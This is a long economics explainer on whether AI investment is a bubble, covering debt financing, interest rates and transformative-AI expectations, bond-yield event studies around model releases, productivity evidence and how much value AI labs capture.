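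AI is also starting to be funded less like the internet companies and more like the telecoms. In the 1990s most speculation was in shares and overall borrowing stayed limited, which is one reason the damage was modest, according to *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (Janeway, 2025). Big technology companies first paid for AI mostly with their own cash, but *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, said they would increasingly have to borrow. By June AI-related companies were issuing record amounts of bonds, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

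### Whether the examples are fair

People who defend bubbles tend to cite the ones that left something useful. In the mid-1820s British investors put £43 million, slightly over 10% of GDP, into foreign loans and new companies, mostly in Latin America. By the 1840s the public regarded this investment as an almost complete loss, according to Odlyzko, and it left Britain no railway network. Hobart and Huber can call this the wrong kind of bubble, but that is much easier to judge afterwards, since these investors probably also believed that the future would be very different from the past.

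A boom isn't always necessary, either, since lasers became a large industry without one. Thompson replies that technology can stall when only a few big companies pay for it. He points to Meta, which by late 2025 had reported costs of $83.2 billion on virtual and augmented reality since 2020, against revenue of $10.8 billion. He suspects that many competing start-ups would have achieved more. That may be true, but people may not have wanted the headsets.

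In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner conclude more cautiously that some bubbles have been catastrophic and others have benefited society. Past cases show that a boom can pay for something valuable, but not how often this happens.

### Waste

Infrastructure that sells cheaply after a crash still took labour and materials to build, so a boom can benefit society overall even if much of the money was badly spent. Suppose a boom spends $300 billion on data centres. Investors recover $100 billion, and users gain $250 billion beyond what they pay. Investors have lost $200 billion, but society as a whole is $50 billion better off. If $200 billion of data centres would have served users just as well, the boom still wasted $100 billion.

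Railway promoters in the 1830s sometimes planned two, three or four rival lines between the same places. Quinn told Harford that relying on a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, which still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally. Odlyzko (2016) also considers the British process wasteful but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because very few experts at the time understood how railways would affect the economy. His argument suggests that what a bubble builds should be compared with what a real government would have built, and nobody knows what that would be for AI.

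Competition can cause overspending even when every company is rational. In a simple model, companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning it equals its share of total spending. Two companies will each spend $25 billion, because beyond that point another dollar adds less than a dollar to a company's expected winnings. Four companies will each spend $18.75 billion, which raises total spending from $50 billion to $75 billion even though the market is worth no more. Each company's extra spending mostly raises its own chance of winning at its rivals' expense.

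*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, builds a more detailed model of this kind, using company accounts and published deals. It estimates that AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much if demand responds less to lower prices. Goldman Sachs expects about $765 billion of AI investment in 2026, according to Wang and Chen. At a ratio of 1.5, about $255 billion of that would be excess. The estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. If many labs can share it, they have less reason to race, although their profits may also be lower.

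### The cost of credit crises

A boom can also harm people who never invested in it. Reuters argues that defenders of bubbles dwell on the long-term benefits and ignore how bad the busts were. American companies laid about 30,000 miles of railway track between 1865 and 1873. Then Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had lent heavily to railways, failed, and the country had years of high unemployment and social unrest. Any estimate of the benefits of those railways should subtract the output lost to that unemployment.

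Investors' losses do more harm to the rest of society when the investment was funded with debt, because losses on debt spread. If a household's shares fall by $10,000, only that household bears the loss. A bank with $10 of its own money behind every $100 of loans fails if it loses more than a tenth of what it lent, and its depositors and other borrowers then suffer too. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* lists who bears the losses as one of four factors that decide how much damage a technology crash does. In its comparison, the end of America's electronics boom in the 1960s barely affected the economy, while the railway crash of the 1870s led to the longest slump in the country's history.

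Quinn takes some comfort from the railway boom of the 1840s because, he says, banks mostly stayed away from it and its collapse had limited effects. Reuters disagrees, saying the mania contributed to the British banking crisis of 1847. Governments can also soften a crash. After 2000, the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to 1%, and the government added a stimulus of tax cuts and spending worth 5.5% of GDP. The recession was mild, but Reuters blames the low interest rates for the housing boom that ended in the crisis of 2008.

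By Quinn's standard, the AI boom has become more dangerous as it has grown. The BIS described the risks to financial stability as moderate in January 2026, but in July its *AI and the global economy* (2026) called the investment surge "increasingly debt-financed".

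## The view that markets underrate transformative AI

AI shares can be overpriced even if markets underrate AI itself. Some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival, within decades or even years. Investors who shared that expectation would change how they save and borrow, which should affect much more than technology shares. In a post first published in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this expectation should raise long-term interest rates, and that rates were far too low for investors to hold it. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were making a very large mistake.

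### Why great wealth or extinction should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If many people save less or borrow more, there is less money to lend and borrowers have to pay more for it. Economists summarise this in a formula for the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation:

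real interest rate ≈ impatience + risk aversion × expected growth

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. Expected growth is how fast people expect consumption per person to grow each year. Risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people consume more. If it is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

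If people's impatience is 1% a year and their risk aversion is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Someone who consumes $100,000 this year and expects to consume $130,000 next year values an extra dollar next year at about 77 cents today, or 76 cents after allowing for impatience, so they will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.31.

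The risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and a 1% yearly chance of it raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point. So the argument doesn't depend on whether AI turns out well or badly.

The formula treats future growth as known. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year.

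| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below the 2.8% the model gives without transformative AI. Real rates in the countries they studied had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. If the market was wrong and long-term rates should have been three percentage points higher, US government bonds were overpriced by about $1 trillion. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

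### Why the argument relies on bonds

A US government bond, called a Treasury, pays the same amount whether or not AI companies make money, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value having money later. Some Treasuries, known as TIPS, make payments that rise with consumer prices, so their yield (the yearly return to someone who buys one today and holds it until it matures) is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate.

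Share prices are harder to interpret because they also depend on profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give several reasons in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their argument. Shares in an AI company are worth nothing if AI kills everyone, so fear of extinction lowers their price, while hope of rapid growth may raise it. A government might also seize the profits, or the winning company might not be listed yet.

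Faster growth can even lower share prices, because it also raises the discount rate. The company in the earlier example will pay its owners $100 billion next year. With 4% growth and a 9% discount rate, it is worth $2 trillion. Suppose AI adds two percentage points to the growth of both the economy and the company. If risk aversion is 1, the discount rate also rises by two points, and the company is still worth $2 trillion. If risk aversion is 2, the discount rate rises by four points, and the company's value falls to $1.43 trillion.

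The same effect makes it harder to justify Anthropic's price. Damodaran's figure of $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue assumed a 10% discount rate. At 13%, with his other assumptions unchanged, the figure would be nearly $1.6 trillion. Someone who thinks markets underrate transformative AI therefore has a reason to bet against long-term bonds, but not necessarily to buy AI shares.

### How closely rates follow expected growth

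There is some evidence for the formula. Chow and colleagues compared forecasts of ten-year growth with real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds across countries. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample of 89 countries, where they had to estimate real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, the difference was only about 0.2 points. Growth forecasts explained about a quarter of the variation in real rates in the first sample and about 1% in the second, so other factors matter a great deal.

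Nobody has good data on how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction. The nearest evidence is on how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't establish how large the effect on interest rates would be.

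The formula can also fail when growth is rapid. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, if growth mainly brings new goods, such as a drug that adds decades of healthy life, even very rich people may still value an extra dollar enough to save it. Similarly, if people care mostly about how much they consume compared with others, growth that enriches everyone equally wouldn't make an extra dollar less valuable. In both cases expected growth would have little effect on interest rates, though expected extinction would still raise them.

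Uncertainty is probably a bigger problem. People who don't know how rich they will be save more in case things go badly, which lowers the real rate by roughly half the square of risk aversion, times the variance of growth. With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 2, the real rate is 7% if growth is certain to be 3%. If growth is equally likely to be −7% or 13%, the average is still 3%, but the real rate is about 5%.

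In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate how productive AI would have to become to justify what five large technology companies are spending on it, and conclude that long-run growth should average about 7% a year. But in their model, the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. This is because AI might bring several more booms or none after the current one, and investors give extra weight to the futures with none, in which they would be poorer. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points.

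If this model is roughly right, fairly low interest rates don't show that investors have dismissed transformative AI. But the model assumes that the companies have judged their spending well, which people who think AI is a bubble dispute.

### What bond yields did when labs released new models

Changes in rates may be easier to interpret than their level, because testing them doesn't require knowing the right level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports an event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around the dates of a given kind of news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

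Treasury yields fell after new AI models were released, although the theory suggests they should rise when a new model makes transformative AI look closer. On average, yields dropped by more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a fall of ten basis points raises the price by about 1%. Andrews said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought growth expectations might rise, and he called the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

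Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often such a fall would occur by chance. They estimated the typical change in yields on each trading day from 30 days before a release to 30 days after it. Where the periods around two releases overlapped, they assumed that the effects added up. They then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. In a second test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They also ran both tests using 15 days either side of each release.

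The paper tests whether good and bad news about AI had different effects, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance, after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
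|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 where forecasts moved closer | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 where forecasts moved further away | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is good for the releases that brought general AI closer, at least over the shorter period, but fairly weak for all 30 releases together. Oddly, yields didn't rise after the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these weren't really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose slightly on average even around those dates.

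They also looked for other causes. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier, and that could have lowered yields by itself. The result remains statistically significant without that date or any other single date, but not without certain sets of two or three. At long maturities, it also holds when the random dates come only from days with other important news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

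### What the falls would imply about growth

In the simplest model, lower real interest rates mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi found that real rates for the period from ten to twenty years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points per AI model release, compared with ordinary dates. If slower expected growth explains the whole fall, dividing by a risk aversion of 2 gives a drop in expected yearly growth of 0.049 percentage points per release, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. If extreme outcomes explain it instead, the yearly probability investors assign to them fell by 0.098 points per release, or 2.93 points in total.

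These numbers are hard to believe. If investors expected long-run growth of 2% a year in 2022, they would now expect only about 0.5%. The probability of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least 26% over a decade. Under the formula, this would have added about three points to the real interest rate, but the 30-year rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimates are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible. Multiplying by 30 also leaves out any news between releases that pushed yields back up.

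Their data are also evidence against extreme outcomes being the only explanation. Extinction would make both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same percentage. But at maturities of about nine years or more, ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS, so investors must have changed their minds about something else too, perhaps long-run inflation.

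In a separate test, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found a much smaller effect. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* reports how four estimates of the "natural" real interest rate, the rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed, changed in the three days around each of 26 releases up to September 2025. The estimates fell by 23 to 35 basis points in total, or about one basis point per release. So far this decade, the natural rate has risen by about one percentage point from its low.

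Believers in transformative AI would predict a rise, but this one didn't happen around AI releases. News about government budgets explains about a fifth of it, and news from the Federal Reserve explains none. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Federal Reserve officials also disagree about which way AI should push rates. Michael Barr has raised his estimate of the natural rate because he expects companies to invest more and households to save less, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will lower costs and inflation. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, this implies a lower natural rate.

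### Open-weight releases

Almost all the models in the study by Andrews and Farboodi were closed, meaning the labs kept their trained parameters secret. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year Treasuries had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points, but after an open release they had risen by 11 to 15. Across all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

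This seriously challenges the idea that AI progress itself lowers yields, because open and closed models use similar technology. Open models are usually less advanced and more often Chinese, but neither difference explained the result. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, which conflicts with what Andrews and Farboodi found. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that moved forecasts earlier, but the evidence was weaker.

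Several things could explain why yields rose after open releases and fell after closed ones. Open models let many companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may need to borrow to do so, which would push interest rates up. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely. But the rise is less certain than the fall, which was more consistent. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend in yields.

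### Why yields might fall on good news about growth

Yields could fall around AI releases even if investors expect faster growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, points out that growth improves the U.S. government's finances, which makes its debt safer. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if growth is 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth raises revenue much more than mandatory spending, because taxes rise with incomes while much of the spending depends on the number of old people.

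Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the market value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by about 70 basis points. The estimate already accounts for faster growth raising real interest rates. In the earlier version of the Andrews and Farboodi study that they cite, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over fifteen days. Lustig, Kung and Paron's estimate implies that investors would need to expect only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth per release to explain that fall.

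That is much easier to believe than a large fall in expected growth, but the explanation has weaknesses. It assumes Congress would keep the extra revenue, but Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after a run of surpluses. If AI made the government less likely to default, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. Yields on company bonds also fell, which a change in the government's finances alone wouldn't explain.

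AI could also make the economy richer but most people poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports on a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Suppose investors and workers each consume $50 now, and AI will raise the investors' consumption to $110 and cut the workers' to $40. Total consumption will rise by half, but the workers will want to save because they expect to have less later. If they are the main buyers of safe bonds, yields will fall.

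The investors in this example should want to borrow from the workers and spend some of their future wealth now, which would push rates back up. Chow and colleagues similarly argue that the wealthy influence prices most, so their wish to spend early would outweigh everyone else's wish to save. Unequal gains can therefore lower rates only if something stops the winners from borrowing much, such as uncertainty about whether they will win. Maryam Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the results would fit with AI mainly benefiting entrepreneurs, but that her team had no specific evidence for this.

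Rates could also fall because people want more safe assets. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others. If $100 billion of income moves from people who save 10% of it to people who save 50%, total saving rises by $40 billion, and some of that money will go into bonds. The economist Ricardo Caballero has built a model in which AI gains raise saving in this way, and the resulting low interest rates help keep AI shares expensive. If the model is right, the same boom could produce both high share prices and low bond yields.

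The bond manager PIMCO suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty explained the fall in yields, but they measured uncertainty about the whole economy's consumption, which need not rise when individual workers become much less sure of their jobs.

### Few events, early leaks and bets on doom

All of these explanations rest on only 30 release dates within 38 months. The analysis uses a period of 61 trading days around each date, so the average trading day falls in more than two periods, and the overlap was worse in 2025, which had 16 releases. Separating the effects requires assuming that every release affects yields in the same way and that the effects add up, but a major new model presumably matters more than a minor update. The results could also be misleading if labs tend to release models when yields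 are about to fall for other reasons.

News of a model can also reach investors before its release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early, and government institutes in the United States and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which fits with leaks. Leaks could help explain why Christensen and Rudebusch, who looked at only three days, found such a small effect. But a fall that begins so early is also harder to attribute to the model, since investors learn about many other things in two or three weeks.

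The original argument, about the level of interest rates, has a different problem. An investor who thinks rates are too low can short government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. If the bonds lose about 20% of their price for each percentage point that rates rise, a three-point rise would earn roughly $60 for every $100 of bonds sold. But an investor who expects AI to kill everyone profits only if other investors come to expect it too before it happens. Someone who expects extreme abundance has a similar problem, because the money would arrive just when they needed it least.

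Chow and colleagues reply that someone who expects extinction can still borrow and spend the money now. If humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year, someone who borrows $10 without interest will repay $5 on average. But few people can borrow large sums for decades at close to the government's interest rate, and those who survive must still repay. Even investors who are convinced that AI will end in disaster may therefore do little to move interest rates, so low rates are weaker evidence against extinction than against rapid growth.

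## How much value AI produces and who keeps it

Bond yields show, at best, what investors expect from AI over decades. Researchers have measured AI's current effects more directly, on single tasks, workers' hours, companies and whole economies, and the gains tend to look smaller the wider the measurement. AI companies keep only part of any gain.

### Tasks and working hours

The clearest measurements compare people doing similar work with and without AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced agents improved the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

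METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a stricter experiment in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, the programmers who returned took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no change. Some had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the real gain was probably larger.

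The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters because most evidence on time savings comes from asking people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers last summer. A third used AI at least once a month and said it saved them an hour or more a week, while 55% did not use it regularly. The 9% of workers who said they saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In information and technology, 74% of workers reported saving at least an hour, compared with 26% in health care.

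If the 9% who reported saving eight or more hours saved ten on average (an assumption), these answers imply an average saving across all workers of a little under 1.8 hours, or about 4.5% of a 40-hour week. American output per hour normally grows by around 2% a year, so a gain of that size should be easy to see in national statistics, but it hasn't appeared yet. The survey may overstate the saving because its respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample. There are also good reasons why saved hours may not become output.

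Scientists report even larger savings. In *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Google has an interest in such a result, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the study recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

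Scientists spend some of the saved time checking what the AI produced. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it this way, so someone who saved seven hours might have gained about five. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If a project needs 100 hours of analysis and 300 hours in the laboratory, halving the analysis time cuts the total from 400 hours to 350, a saving of 12.5%. Even if AI did the analysis instantly, the project would still take 300 hours, a saving of 25%.

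### Why companies gain less than their workers report

Executives see much smaller effects than their employees do. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

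Surveys by consulting firms have found similar results. *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026) cites BCG research in which 5% of companies were getting value from AI at scale and 60% were getting little. It also cites a Bain survey in which 90% of companies were increasing their AI budgets despite disappointing returns. Consulting firms sell help with this problem, so they have some reason to find it widespread, but the executives' answers are hard to dismiss as marketing.

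An employee can save time without the company gaining anything. If an accountant finishes a week's reports in 30 hours instead of 35 and her salary stays the same, her employer benefits only if she does something useful with the other five hours or if the company eventually needs fewer accountants. Employers seem to be starting to fill this time with more work. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI reported that their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it.

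There is little sign so far that heavy users of AI are saving money by cutting staff. In a Financial Times analysis of nearly 22,000 American companies, those investing most in AI had increased their white-collar workforce by 10.2%. AI may not have created those jobs, since growing companies have more money to spend on new technology.

One company's gain from AI can also be another's loss. If an advertising agency uses AI to write better pitches and wins a $1 million client from a rival, its revenue per worker rises and its rival's falls, but the country produces no more advertising than before. An agency that uses AI to make the same campaign with half the staff raises national productivity, but only once the other half find work elsewhere.

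### GDP growth from building data centres

AI has affected national output in two ways. Companies have spent huge sums on data centres, which adds to demand, and people who use AI may produce more per hour, which adds to supply. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, estimated the first effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

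By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. About three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, mainly computers. When an American company spends $100 on a foreign chip, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. The boom in share prices raised GDP by about as much as the data centres did, because richer shareholders spend more. Together the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

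The model also assumes that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when demand is strong, which holds back other spending. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) similarly finds that lower housing investment offsets the pressure that data centres put on rates. According to Furman, private investment outside data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though he doesn't attribute all of the decline to AI.

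None of this measures whether AI is useful. An American builder's work on a data centre counts towards GDP in the year it is done, even if the chips inside later sit idle. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large".

### The search for a productivity gain

In July, Furman told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total to the growth in American output per hour since the end of 2019. Output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year, or about 14% over six and a half years, so AI's part would be less than 4% of the growth. Furman's figures on data centres imply an annual GDP of about $34 trillion, so half a percent is still about $170 billion a year.

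In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, holds the same view, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

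Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told 冯 that the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which is the part of growth left over after allowing for extra workers and equipment. If output per hour rises 5% after a company doubles its number of computers, the extra computers may account for the whole increase. Mihov calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026. This weakens the case for treating faster growth in output per hour as proof of AI's value, particularly during a boom in computer purchases.

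Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, interprets the same period very differently. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase". One good year is weak evidence, since productivity figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them. But Brynjolfsson also has a theory of why the gains from AI would arrive late.

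### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or AI, raises productivity only after companies have redesigned their processes around it, retrained staff and found out what works. This effort is an investment, but national statistics mostly leave it out because it produces nothing that anyone can buy or count.

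Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the company's work around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, but if the redesign is worth $1 million, the company's total output hasn't changed. Two years later, all 100 employees are back at their usual jobs and produce $12 million using the new methods. Measured productivity is now a third higher than at its low, but 20% higher than at the start. On a graph, it dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

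For a whole economy, the error depends on how fast companies are making these hidden investments and how much they have already built up:

error in measured productivity growth ≈ (hidden capital's share of income × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)

Early on, hidden investment grows fast but has built up little capital. Suppose hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 50% in a year, while hidden capital earns 1% of income and grows by 40%. Measured productivity growth is then 0.6 percentage points too low (0.4 − 1.0). Years later, hidden investment might be 3% of output and growing by 2%, while hidden capital earns 5% of income and grows by 10%. Measured growth is then about 0.4 points too high, because the statistics include the return on old investments but not the investments themselves.

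Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would make American total factor productivity 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figure. Electricity followed a similar course. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that factories had been laid out around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electric motors allowed a much better layout, but the gains did not arrive until after 1914–17, when manufacturers had begun experimenting with new production methods.

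Furman sees the same pattern in companies today. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet produced more as a result, so their productivity has fallen. Most have hardly begun. Perhaps 10% have found uses that raise their productivity a lot. He expects the others to catch up even if AI models stopped improving, because companies use only a fraction of what current models can do.

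The dip in productivity that the J-curve predicts looks the same whether or not a recovery follows. A company that reorganises around a useless technology also spends money and produces less. The theory would have much better support if companies that spent heavily on reorganisation in 2024 and 2025 pulled clearly ahead of similar ones that didn't. Until someone shows that, the J-curve is a good reason not to read too much into weak productivity figures, but it gives little reason to assume that large gains are coming.

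### What users gain without paying for it

Much of AI's benefit may never appear in productivity statistics because so much AI use is free. Economists can estimate this consumer surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a while. In August 2025 Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson wrote in The Wall Street Journal that American users of generative AI wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. About 82 million adults used it, so the yearly benefit came to about $97 billion in 2024. This method can overstate the benefit, because people may name a higher price to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few enthusiasts can pull up the average. But AI has gained many users and the models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the benefit today is probably larger.

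Little of that money reaches AI companies as subscriptions. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) finds, from the card payments of 174 million American consumers, that about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Nearly all were on plans costing $30 a month or less. If the same share applies to all of America's roughly 270 million adults, about 8 million people subscribe. At $360 a year each, they would pay under $3 billion in total. Some pay for two services, and labs can also sell advertising, but these consumers still get far more value than they pay for. The labs' total revenue is much larger because businesses pay much more.

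Past technologies also created much value that went to users rather than producers. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access.

### How little innovators usually keep

William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Harford's figure of 3.7% also comes from Nordhaus's research.

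His method measures how much of the saving from a cost-cutting technology goes into profits and how much into lower prices. He counted only profits above a normal return on investment and risk as innovation profits. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit in the first year and that their profits then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and rivals copied or improved on the idea.

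A simplified example shows how an inventor who captures 7% of an invention's benefit in the first year can end up with 2.2% of its total value. Suppose the invention produces a benefit of $100 a year for ever. The inventor earns $7 in the first year, and this profit falls by 20% each year. At a discount rate of 9%, and counting the first year in full, the whole benefit is worth about $1,211 today. The inventor's profits are worth about $26, or 2.2% of that, because most of the benefit arrives after the inventor can no longer capture much of it.

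Nordhaus applied this to the internet boom. He calculated that if technology companies could keep 90% of the benefit from faster productivity growth in their industries, their shares should have gained about $6 trillion, close to their actual gain between 1995 and 2000. At the capture rate he found for the whole economy, the gain should have been about $400 billion. He suggested that part of the bubble may have come from investors overestimating how much of the benefit companies would keep. Even if investors were right about the internet, this mistake could have led them to overestimate the gain in share value by a factor of 15.

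An average over half a century is only a starting point for AI, because it combines discoveries that anyone could copy with strongly patented drugs, whose makers keep a much larger share of the value. Frontier AI models are expensive to develop and few companies can build them, which should help the labs keep more of the value. But software is cheap to copy, and Nordhaus found some evidence that technology companies in the 1990s kept even less than the average.

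### How much labs can charge

The pricing power of a lab depends on how many customers it would lose by charging more. For a company that sets its price to maximise profit, basic economics gives a simple rule:

(price − cost of serving one more customer) / price = 1 / percentage of customers lost when the price rises by 1%

If a 1% price rise drives away 2% of customers, the most profitable margin is 50% of the price, or $10 on a $20 subscription. If it drives away 5%, the most profitable margin is 20%, or $4. The lab has to pay for research and training its next model out of this margin, so the difference can determine whether it makes a profit.

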